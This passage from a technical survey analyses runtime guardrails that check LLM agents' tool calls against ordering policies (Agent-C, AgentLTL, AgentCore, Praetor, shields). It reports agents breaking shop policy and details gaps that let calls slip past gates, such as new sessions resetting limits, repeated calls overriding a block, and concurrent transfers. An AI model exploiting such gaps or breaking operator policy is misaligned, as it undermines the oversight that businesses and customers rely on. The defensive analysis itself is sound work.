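Each call can still easily be kept legal when tools return results during a run. The harness can keep the automaton's state while a tool runs, update it with the result, and compute the look-ahead from there. Guaranteeing a legal ending is harder because the sampler doesn't choose the results. If authentication fails on the last permitted attempt, a run that requires a refund may have no legal ending left, even though the look-ahead gave a legal ending positive probability before the call.

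A tool result can also make the estimate wrong, because an HMM distilled from the language model's own writing may have no useful hidden state for a result such as "card expired". *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes a possible remedy. The language model reads the text so far, a small added layer turns its internal state into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states, and the HMM computes the look-ahead from those probabilities. An agent could repeat this after every tool result.

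When legality depends on tool results, even a perfect look-ahead can't make the agent's runs match the exact proportions found among legal runs. Suppose every legal run needs a successful authentication, the agent has one attempt, and customers succeed 70% of the time. Authentication succeeds in every legal run, but the agent can't make it succeed more than 70% of the time, whichever calls it chooses. The look-ahead is still useful for comparing calls by their chance of leading to a legal ending.

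Another problem with the Monte Carlo methods is that they discard partial or complete sequences, which doesn't undo tool calls that have already run, such as a refund. An agent can use these methods to draft a plan before anything runs, to write the text between two tool results, or to try out calls in a simulation.

Length may also be an obstacle. The tests covered at most a few hundred tokens, and a single tool result can be longer than that. One untested option is to train an HMM on recorded runs, with each symbol representing a whole call and its outcome, such as "authentication succeeded". A run of twenty calls would then have twenty symbols, and the harness would need the look-ahead only when the model chooses its next tool.

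## Agent-C: checking each tool call with a logic solver

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025, uses a logic solver to test whether a legal ending exists each time the agent proposes a complete tool call. Unlike Ctrl-G and its successors, it doesn't estimate how likely a run is to end legally, so it needs no model of the agent's probabilities. Its rules can refer to the arguments and results of every call in the trace, whereas a token mask like ToolDec's would need extra automaton states to track each customer or order that a rule involves.

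### Authentication before order details

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify her first, by email address or by name and postcode. In a test with DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges each call, the agent looked up the order and told her what was in it without first identifying her.

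Agent-C's rule for the tool get_order_details requires that the agent has already called find_user_id_by_email, that the call returned a user ID instead of an error, that the ID matches the owner of the requested order, and that the order exists. Agent-C looks up the order's owner in the shop's database, using a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies. Kamath and colleagues call this a state check. A similar rule, joined to the first by "or", covers identification by name and postcode.

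Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can express statements about all positions in a trace or about at least one. Without the checks for errors and missing orders, the email rule becomes

∀t [ tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ result(t′) = owner(order(t)) ) ].

Whenever the agent requests order details at position t, it has looked up a user by email at an earlier position t′ and got the ID of that order's owner.

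### The rule language

The language has five basic forms, and each can include conditions on the arguments.

| Form | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before(P, Q) | Every call to P has an earlier call to Q | Open a file before reading it |
| After(P, Q) | Every call to P has a later call to Q | Close every opened file |
| Seq(P, Q) | The run contains a call to P and a later call to Q | Use a resource, then dispose of it |
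| Forall(P) | Every call to P meets a condition | Never delete the folder "/root" |
| Exists(P) | At least one call to P meets a condition | Create resource 456 |

Designers can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "not Seq(exchange, exchange)" allows at most one exchange. None of the forms can refer to the call immediately before or after another, so the language can't express the strict refund rule, which requires every refund to come directly after an authentication. Kamath and colleagues note that one could add forms that can.

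Combining forms can also produce a rule that is weaker than intended. To require three calls in a given order, Kamath and colleagues suggest joining one Seq for each pair of calls. Suppose a designer wants an authentication (A), then a search (S), then a refund (R). The run SARS satisfies all three pairs, because A comes before the second S, the first S comes before R, and A comes before R. But the run never has A, S and R in that order.

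### What the solver checks

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and encodes the trace as a formula that specifies what happened at each position. It combines this formula with the rules and passes both to Z3, a widely used solver. Z3 then searches for a way to fill in the later positions so that every rule holds and the run eventually ends. If it finds one, the combined formula is satisfiable and the call may run.

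Suppose the agent opens Sofia Li's conversation with get_order_details. The rule requires authentication before this call, but the call is the first one, and no later call can change that. The formula is unsatisfiable, so Agent-C rejects the call. If the agent then looks her up by email and proposes the same call again, the state check finds that she owns the order. The formula is now satisfiable, because the run could legally end after this call.

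Agent-C must check rules about later calls again at the end of the run. Under After(open, close), the agent may open a file because a later call could close it. When the model replies without a tool call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. The marker rules out further calls, so the formula is unsatisfiable if the file is still open.

The solver can also detect dead ends that several rules create together, even when no single rule forbids the call. If the rules contradict each other completely, even an empty trace fails the test, so a designer can detect the contradiction before the agent runs.

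No algorithm can decide the satisfiability of every first-order formula, so Z3 sometimes returns no result. Agent-C approves a call only if Z3 finds the formula satisfiable within two minutes. A timeout can therefore block a legal call but can't let an illegal one through.

The solver is useful when a rule requires something to happen later. Many rules concern only the proposed call and the calls before it. If all the rules are like this, a program can check the trace directly without a solver, because a trace that is legal so far can stop there without breaking a rule.

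### Trying again after a rejection

For models with open weights, Agent-C works inside token generation. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes it and lets the model try again. If the solver rejects the complete call, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and samples again, with penalties that make the same violation less likely.

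Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so with these models Agent-C can't go back to the middle of an answer. Instead, it requests a complete response, checks the call in it, and resends the whole prompt if the call is illegal. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Tasks | Method | Tasks completed legally | Tokens written per request | Tokens rejected per request |
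|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Backtracking | 42.1% | 359 | 18 |
| Retail | Asking again | 36.5% | 600 | 257 |
| Airline | Backtracking | 39.3% | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | Asking again | 36.7% | 899 | 498 |

Both methods have a limited number of attempts. If none produces a legal call, Agent-C records an error message listing possible reasons, and the model receives this message before it tries again. The message probably matters most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran at temperature zero. At that setting, a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt unchanged may not help.

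When Agent-C rejects a call, it samples another. This is similar to masking, but it applies to whole calls instead of tokens, so Agent-C doesn't find the best legal sequence or keep legal runs in their original proportions.

### Results on τ-bench

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in all of them. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt stated the rule against it.

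The researchers ran every task three times. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy, and utility is the share that follow the policy and also complete the task. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model and kind of task. The table shows conformance without a guardrail.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary airline (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
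| Adversarial retail (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial airline (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All tasks (199) | 77.4% | 83.7% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of ordinary and adversarial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of ordinary retail runs but in 13 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks.

In the paper's abstract, Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised utility from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Their detailed results for the ordinary tasks are lower, with average utility rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. They use these lower figures in the ICLR 2026 version of the abstract. On the lower figures, the gain is about three points for each model. Some or all of it may come from the definition of utility, which counts a run as a failure if it completes the task but breaks a rule. An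 agent can therefore gain utility by doing the same work legally.

The open models were three sizes of Qwen3. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard and AgentSpec. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, a 2026 paper on a rival system, describes AgentSpec's rules as combining a trigger, a condition on the current situation and an action. In the tests, that action was to reject the call.

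| Guardrail | Average conformance, all Qwen3 models | Retail utility, Qwen3-32B | Airline utility, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard's low retail utility shows that rejecting too many calls can make an agent less useful. In one task that Kamath and colleagues describe, it missed the unauthenticated look-up and then blocked many later calls. AgentSpec did better, but in another task it let an authenticated customer's agent open someone else's order, because nothing checked that the order belonged to the customer. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so its results also depend on how well they used a competing system's language. They didn't test either guardrail with the closed models because, they argue, neither can guarantee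 conformance.

### Newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which date from 2025. Newer models still break rules, although the benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on business tasks that contained traps, such as false messages planted in company records. The models committed a violation in 40% of the runs that produced an answer. The four best, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did so in 22–24%. Most of these violations involved false claims, leaks or planted instructions, which ordering rules alone wouldn't prevent.

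On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), 91.2% of 2,640 runs with policy constraints passed every check for forbidden actions. Most failures there came from incomplete work.

The evidence on guardrails is also mixed. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 207 tasks. Existing methods reached at most 93% conformance, while its own method reached 100%. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured several gates on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found no significant effect.

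### What perfect conformance covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C approves only calls that leave at least one legal continuation, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. If they measured conformance with the same rules Agent-C enforces, a result of 100% mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The reported harm rate of 0% adds little evidence, because a run counts as harmful only if it also breaks the policy.

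The second proof doesn't cover runs in which the model stops before making a required call. Agent-C detects the missing call and ends the run with an error, but it can't force the model to make the call.

This is compatible with perfect conformance on τ-bench because the retail rules printed in the paper only restrict what must come before a call. The instructions for writing rules also explain only Before and the negation of Seq. A run that has obeyed such rules can stop at any time, so it can reach the error ending only if the solver fails to answer. The results are therefore good evidence about safety rules, but little evidence about how often an agent would meet an obligation such as closing its files.

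The agent may also fail to find the remaining calls even when the formula is satisfiable. The model may propose illegal calls until its attempts run out, read the error message and do the same again. The solver can assume that future tool calls will return whatever the rules need, but real tools may not. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* points out that Agent-C doesn't separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the agent.

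The guarantee also depends on how well the rules express the policy. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the printed rule accepts any payment ID that contains the text "gift_card". Unless another check prevents it, the agent could send a refund to someone else's gift card.

The rules also cannot verify that the customer gave explicit approval, which the policy requires before the agent changes an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed to record the approval in the trace, and their rules require the agent to call it before making the change. The rules can check only that the agent made this call.

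State checks are only as reliable as the data they read. Agent-C assumes no other process changes the data during a run, but in a real shop, a warehouse might dispatch an order just after Agent-C has checked that it is still pending. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly requires trustworthy records of where data came from in order to enforce rules that depend on history.

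### From a written policy to rules

Few companies have staff who can write first-order rules, so Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the retail policy. They gave it the policy, descriptions of the tools and an example rule. With Claude's rules, Qwen3-8B had 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

The paper prints both versions of the rule for get_user_details, which opens a customer's profile. The handwritten rule requires the requested user ID to match the ID that the authentication returned. The model's version adds conditions about other tools, but its identity check requires only that some authentication succeeded. If no other rule prevents it, a customer who authenticates as Li could ask for García's profile and get it. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. They tested the rules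 on ordinary tasks, in which customers have little reason to request other people's data, so the test was unlikely to reveal the difference. The adversarial tasks would have been a better test.

This kind of mistake is common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that models write syntactically valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time but capture the intended meaning much less reliably. A solver can't detect these errors because a formula with the wrong meaning can still be syntactically valid.

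One remedy is to have a second model criticise the draft. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses this kind of critique loop to produce rules for medical agents, and reports that they cover substantially more of the written policy than the handcoded rules in earlier work. He and colleagues have a language model draft the rules, then go through the policy clause by clause themselves, validating each rule and adding any that are missing.

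### Helping the agent recover

Agent-C reports a failed call to the model, but it doesn't work out which calls would complete the task. A method by He and colleagues addresses this by having a language model write a plan as a small program, with branches for different tool results. Before any tool runs, the program verifier Dafny checks that every branch obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck.

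In the paper's example, an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, provided that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. The first plan looks up the reservation, checks the time and cancels, but it doesn't check whether any flights have been taken. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. During the run, a monitor still checks every call, because the agent may depart from the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps in the plan and can choose one.

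On average, this method completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best existing method. But the plan doesn't guarantee success. Some plans are still only partly verified when the repair attempts run out, and the agent then has to work from a plan that may contain mistakes.

### The time cost

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds with no guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no guardrail. Agent-C used 70 gigabytes of graphics memory, up from 68 with no guardrail. DynaGuard used 81 because it runs a second language model.

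The relative slowdown was larger for the smaller models. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, tasks took 1.8 to 2.2 times as long as without a guardrail. The extra time was roughly 90 to 180 seconds per task at all three sizes, which suggests that much of it doesn't depend on the language model's speed. The solver is one likely cause, but Kamath and colleagues don't report its time separately. The agent also takes more steps when it has to authenticate customers and replace rejected calls.

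Agent-C reduces the solver's work by reusing results from earlier checks in the same run. *VIGIL* (2026), a later monitor, also uses a solver and makes each decision with a single query. For rules that only restrict what must come before a call, the monitor by He and colleagues evaluates the rules directly on the trace and the proposed call, so it doesn't have to search for a continuation.

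## AgentLTL: temporal-logic rules as a gate and as a training reward

Agent-C's formulas refer to positions in the trace, such as a call at t and an earlier one at t′. Temporal logic replaces the positions with a few operators, such as "always" and "eventually", which makes most ordering rules shorter. AgentLTL, released in July 2026, uses the same set of temporal-logic rules in a gate that checks them before each call and in a training procedure that rewards a model for following them.

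### Three rules in symbols

A temporal formula is true or false at each position in a run, and a run satisfies a rule if the rule's formula is true at the first position. Five operators are enough to express the rules in this section.

| Operator | Meaning at a given position |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | There is a next call, and φ is true there |
| F φ ("finally") | φ is true here or at some later call |
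| G φ ("globally") | φ is true here and at every later call |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true here or later, and φ is true at every call before that |
| φ W ψ ("weak until") | The same, except that ψ may never become true if φ stays true to the end |

Let S, A and R be true where the call is a search, an authentication or a refund. Three rules then look like this:

| Rule | Formula | Legal run | Illegal run |
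|---|---|---|---|
| An authentication comes some time before any refund | ¬R W A | SAR | SRA |
| The agent closes every file it opens | G(open → F close) | open, read, close | open, read |
| Every authentication leads directly to a refund | G(A → X R) | SAR | ASR |

The first rule uses the weak until because an agent that never issues a refund doesn't have to authenticate anyone. With the ordinary until, a run of two searches would be illegal.

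In linear temporal logic on finite traces, the last call has no successor, so X R is false there and the complete run SA breaks the third rule. If a gate applied this test to an unfinished run, it would refuse every authentication, so it should refuse a call only if every continuation would break the rule. A refund can still follow SA, but no continuation can repair AS, which is therefore called a bad prefix. Elkoussy and Perez's gate enforces only rules that have bad prefixes. The file rule has none, so AgentLTL checks it when the run ends.

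AgentLTL evaluates its formulas directly on the trace, which avoids building the huge automata that some formulas need. But the gate tests each rule separately, so it can miss dead ends that several rules create together. In the earlier example, a run must contain a refund directly after an authentication and may contain only one authentication. AgentLTL's gate would allow the search in AS because each rule could still be satisfied on its own, while Agent-C's solver would reject it.

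### Arguments and missing calls

AgentLTL adds quantifiers to match arguments across tool calls. A designer writes a small function that extracts a list of values from the trace, such as the customers who received refunds, and the software checks the formula once for each value. If the agent authenticated Li and refunded García, the list contains García, and the check fails because the agent never authenticated him.

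A rule that starts with "for every" holds automatically when there is nothing to check. This affected an experiment in which agents answered questions about 16 software repositories. The rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in source code that the agent had read. A stricter prompt increased the share of answers that passed, but for the two larger models most of the extra passes were refusals, which name no files or functions.

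AgentLTL's ready-made condition Before(A, R) is true only if both an authentication and a refund occur and the first authentication comes before the first refund, so a run without a refund breaks it. A designer who wants to require authentication only when there is a refund has to write "no refund, or Before(A, R)". Another ready-made condition, Called, tests whether a tool was used, but its definition is ambiguous. The text defines it over the whole trace, in which case "every search is eventually followed by a citation" would accept a run that cites first and searches afterwards. In the paper's worked example, Called checks only the rest of the run, which gives the intended meaning.

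### A score for partial compliance

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Elkoussy and Perez derive the rules for each task from a reference run that solves it. A rule about the order of the whole sequence has weight 4, rules about the order of two calls or the number of calls have weight 3, and rules about which of two branches to take have weight 2. Rules about arguments copied from the prompt have weight 1.5. Rules that require all arguments to match exactly have only weight 1, because one arithmetic mistake can make every later argument wrong.

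Suppose the reference run is AR, with a refund of €10. Four of the resulting rules, with their weights in parentheses, are that A and R occur in that order (4), the first A precedes the first R (3), there is exactly one refund (3), and some refund is for €10 (1.5). These weights total 11.5.

| Run | Broken rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AR | None | 1 |
| ARR | One refund only | 1 − 3/11.5 = 0.74 |
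| RA | Both order rules | 1 − 7/11.5 = 0.39 |
| A | All four | 0 |

The score measures how much of the procedure the agent carried out, not how much harm it did. An agent that pays twice gets 0.74, while one that authenticates the customer and then stops gets 0.

### The gate experiment

The benchmark has twelve task templates, each with five levels of difficulty, and each task needs between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. In one task, the model calls tool_a with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each even result once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches 10. The tool returns 2 and then 5, so the answer is 2 + 5 + 5 = 12.

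Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times in each of three settings. The first had no gate. In the second, "block-and-warn", the gate withheld an illegal call and sent the model a warning. In the third, "soft-block", the gate also withheld illegal calls but ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance score as a percentage and the share of correct final answers.

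| Model | Compliance: no gate | Warn | Soft-block | Correct: no gate | Warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 96.1 | 87.7 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 86.7 | 53.0 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
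| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.3 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved steeply. Accuracy fell for the other five models, including by 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper's conclusion that the gate helps weaker models without reducing correctness is too favourable, because the weakest model lost 2.5 points of accuracy.

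According to the paper's text, soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in the detailed results it was worst for three on compliance and for five on accuracy. Ending a run prevents the agent from recovering, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that it can also do damage outside a simulation, for instance by leaving a transaction half finished.

Block-and-warn doesn't strictly enforce a rule, because if the model immediately repeats a call the gate has withheld, the gate treats the repetition as deliberate and lets the call through. This happened in about 3,200 of roughly 135,000 interventions. A designer who needed strict enforcement, as for a refund rule, would have to switch this override off.

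The record of interventions also raises doubts about what the gate enforced. More than 90% of the interventions came from two kinds of rule. One requires the reference sequence to appear in the run, possibly with other calls in between, and the other requires some call with given arguments. As the paper defines them, neither kind has a bad prefix, because later calls can always satisfy the rule. The gate must therefore have used a stricter test than the published one, perhaps by comparing each call with the next call in the reference run. Such a test would also block harmless changes of order, which may be why accurate models lost so much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the right answer in 94.4% of its ungated runs but followed the full reference order in only about 15% of cases.

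### The score as a reward

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes its better attempts more probable. There were 300 training tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The reward for an attempt was

0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × exp(−d),

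where d counts the changes needed to turn the attempt into the reference run. A missing, extra or wrong tool counts as 1, and the right tool with wrong arguments counts as 0.5.

| Test | Correct: before | After | Compliance: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns absent from training (39 tasks) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 62.8 | 80.3 |
| New tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 64.7 | 77.2 |
| The full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 56.2 | 77.5 |

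On the unfamiliar patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 points and compliance by 17.5. On the full benchmark, the trained model averaged 9 calls per task, down from about 50. Since accuracy rose just as much when the tools had new names, the model probably learned something about following procedures and not only the names of the tools. But the reward also gives credit for correct answers and for imitating the reference run, so the improvement can't be attributed to the temporal rules alone. The model got worse at one type of task, fixed nested loops, solving six of seven before training and one of seven afterwards.

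A reward can make violations rarer, but it can't rule them out, because training never lowers a call's probability to exactly zero. If a trained agent broke the refund rule in 1% of conversations, a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would still have about 100 violations a day.

The reward also lets a good result compensate for a violation. In the refund example, suppose ARR ends with the correct answer. Its compliance is 0.74 and it has one extra call, so its reward is 0.37 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.71. An agent that authenticates the customer and stops without answering gets 0.09. Training would therefore strongly favour paying twice over not paying at all. A higher weight for the refund rule would change this, but the agent would still receive the reward only after paying out the money.

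Training and a gate can still work well together. A trained agent should make fewer calls that the gate refuses, and masking should distort its choices less. Elkoussy and Perez tested the gate and the training on different models, so their results don't show how large this benefit is.

### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon sells a gate of this kind as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The basic version left its trial phase in March (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It intercepts each call before it reaches a tool and checks it against the customer's rules, without looking at earlier calls. Temporal policies also take earlier calls into account. Designers write these policies in a language called Dogwood. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Dogwood's operators are built on a temporal logic with quantifiers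 and time limits.

The gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. For each call it permits, it records a request, and later either a response, if the tool succeeded, or an error. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for an agent that can look up accounts and transfer money:

| Rule | How the gateway checks it |
|---|---|
| Transfer money only to an account that the agent has looked up | A look-up in the past hour returned the same account number |
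| Use each approval once | No transfer has succeeded since the last approval |
| At most three transfers in five minutes | It counts the requests, including the current one |
| Total transfers below $3,000 in five minutes | It adds up the requested amounts, including the current one |

The second rule uses "since", the backward-looking counterpart of "until". The same pattern can require a fresh authentication for each refund.

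All of these operators look back from the current request, so the gateway can always decide at once. For the same reason, a designer can't use them to require the agent to close a file later. The time limits also change what a rule means, for instance from "some time before" to "within the past hour", and no window can be longer than 24 hours. AWS's *Temporal policies* also lists limits of 25 temporal policies per set of rules and three temporal operators per policy.

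Overlapping calls can defeat a rule that checks the wrong kind of event. InfoQ describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive before any has finished. A rule that adds up responses gets zero each time and permits all three. The rule in the table adds up requests, so it permits the first transfer and refuses the second. The approval rule does check responses, so two simultaneous transfers could both use one approval. AWS advises developers to wait for a tool's response before sending any call that depends on it.

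The gateway keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets every count and total. AWS warns that limits based on these don't stop a determined caller. A new session is less of a risk for rules about prerequisites, because it also erases earlier authentications and the agent has to repeat them. The history is also lost when a company adds or changes a temporal policy, because the gateway then ends all open sessions.

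### Learning the automaton from past runs

AgentLTL and AgentCore both need someone to write the rules. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a "behavioural firewall" that instead derives an automaton from recorded runs that people have checked and found harmless. Praetor then refuses any call that doesn't fit the automaton.

Each state consists of a tool's name and the names of up to three tools called just before it. If the records contain the runs SAR and SSAR, where S is a search, a search at the start of a run and a search after another search are different states. Praetor adds a transition wherever one state follows another in the records, and stores the arguments recorded on that transition. A new number must fall within the recorded range, widened by 5%. Categories and sensitive arguments, such as file paths, must match a recorded value exactly. For other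 free text, Praetor converts each string into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts new text if its list is close enough to the average of the recorded ones.

Finally, Praetor removes states with fewer than three recorded moves out of them, because so few examples give little evidence of which arguments are normal. (Taken literally, this step would also remove the last state of every run, then the state before it, and so on, so the software presumably treats final states differently.) An agent with 15 tools could have up to 50,625 states, but Praetor kept 450. Each check takes about 2.2 milliseconds.

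This method blocks legal sequences that nobody has recorded. If the records contain only SAR and SSAR, Praetor refuses the second search in SASR, although the customer has authenticated and the rule allows it. It can also refuse a rare recorded procedure, because the pruning removes states with only one or two examples. In Dang's tests, 2.0% of harmless tasks failed. The firewall stays in the same state after a refusal, so the agent can try another call. If a person reviews and approves the refused call, Praetor adds it at the next scheduled update, such as an overnight one, which is too late for the customer who needed it.

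Dang designed Praetor for agents with a single narrow role, whose runs resemble one another. An agent with many tools and open-ended tasks would produce unfamiliar sequences more often, and the failure rate would probably rise.

A learned automaton, like a graph built from past runs, can permit illegal sequences. Praetor's state depends only on the last four calls, so it is the same after ASSSS (authentication, then four searches) as after SSSS. If one recorded run begins with ASSSSR, where R is a refund, and others begin with SSSS, Praetor also permits SSSSR, a refund without authentication. Praetor also doesn't mark the states in which a run may stop, so it can't require an agent to finish anything.

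Recorded runs seem regular enough to summarise as automata. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports that automata with 7 to 43 states could represent each of twelve public collections of agent runs, and that they reproduced new runs from the same collections almost perfectly, with a fitness of at least 0.997 out of 1. This is good evidence that the automata permit what agents normally do, but it doesn't show that they forbid anything harmful, because an automaton with a single state that allowed every call would also reproduce every run.

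### Several agents and no single log

AgentLTL, AgentCore and Praetor check a call against one ordered history. When several agents work at the same time and exchange messages, each agent knows only its own actions and what it has learned from messages. Bollig (2026) defines rules for this situation in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*.

In Bollig's example, three agents handle a change to a program. One runs tests, one looks for security problems, and the third, the committer, decides whether to merge the change. The first tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A later test fails, but the committer has to decide before the message about it arrives. In a central log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the decision, so a monitor that read this log would block the merge, even though the committer could not yet know about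 the failure.

Causal Past Logic therefore evaluates a rule using only events that could have influenced the decision. An event counts if the same agent experienced it earlier, or if a chain of messages connects it to the decision. The logic has the backward-looking operators "previous" and "since", and adds @B(φ), which means that φ was true at the latest event of agent B that is visible from here. The committer's rule for the tests is

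@tester( (status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) since status = passed ).

The first condition is that, according to the latest news from the tester, the tests have passed and have not failed or restarted since. The second is that this news concerns the version the committer is about to merge. Both conditions hold in the example, so the committer may merge a change that has already failed a test. The merge is legal given what the committer knew. A company that can't accept this has to make the committer wait for a final report from the tester.

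To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a table with one row for every agent. Each row contains the number of that agent's events known to the table's owner, and the truth values of the relevant formulas at the latest of those events. Every message carries a copy of the sender's table, and the receiver copies only the rows with higher counts than its own. If the committer's table has a count of five for the tester and a delayed message has a count of three, the committer keeps its own row, so messages that arrive in the wrong order don't replace newer information with older. Bollig proved that this procedure always gives the same truth values as the definition of the logic, and checked the main steps of the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

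For the code-review rule, updating the table took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages. The table added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Tables grow with the number of agents. In a test with a different rule, the added data rose from 1.1 kilobytes for two agents to 17 kilobytes for 32 agents.

Bollig also asked a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra to write two small workflows with such rules, three times each. All six final versions worked, but in one attempt the coding agent first put "since" outside the @ operator. The rule then referred to the history of the agent making the decision instead of the agent whose status mattered. The coding agent found and corrected the mistake when it ran its own tests.

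## Shields: staying legal when tools can fail

An agent chooses its calls but not their results. Viterbi search plans as if every call will succeed, and Agent-C's solver checks only that some continuation would be legal, so both may depend on results that never come. Researchers in reinforcement learning use a stricter test, treating the run as a game in which the agent picks each call and the environment, as its opponent, picks the result. A component called a shield permits a call only if the agent can stay legal afterwards whatever the environment does. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed this method for agents that learn by trial and error, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

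### A hold that must be released

Suppose a bank's agent can place a hold on a customer's account, which freezes the money in it. The rule is that a successful release must follow within k calls. Placing a hold always works. A release can fail, but never twice in a row.

If k = 1, the agent must never place a hold, because the next call would have to be a successful release and that release may fail. If k = 2, the agent may place a hold as long as its next call is a release. If the first release fails, the second one will work.

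A gate that checks only whether some legal continuation exists permits the hold in both cases, because the first release might succeed. With k = 2, it also permits a search immediately after the hold, which leaves only one call for a release that may fail.

If a release could fail up to m times in a row, k would have to be at least m + 1. With no limit on failures, no deadline would be long enough, and a shield would never permit a hold.

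### Working backwards from the violations

The computation needs a graph of the game. Each state records whether the account is on hold, how many calls are left, and whether a release has just failed. For k = 2, the graph looks like this:

| State | Call | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | Search | No hold |
| No hold | Hold | Two calls left |
| Two calls left | Release | No hold, or one call left after a failure |
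| Two calls left | Search | One call left, release untried |
| One call left after a failure | Release | No hold |
| One call left after a failure | Search | Rule broken |
| One call left, release untried | Release | No hold, or rule broken |
| One call left, release untried | Search | Rule broken |

Let W₀ be the set of all states in which no rule has been broken. Each round keeps only the states that offer at least one call whose possible results all stay in the set:

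Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : for some call a, every possible result of a in s leads to Wᵢ }.

The computation stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region, and the shield permits a call only if all its possible results lead into W.

In the example, the first round removes "one call left, release untried", because either call might break the rule. The second round removes nothing, because a release from "two calls left" stays inside the set, even though a search now leads outside it. The shield therefore allows the hold, and after it only release calls until one succeeds. With k = 1, a hold would lead to the removed state, so the shield blocks it, but the agent can keep searching.

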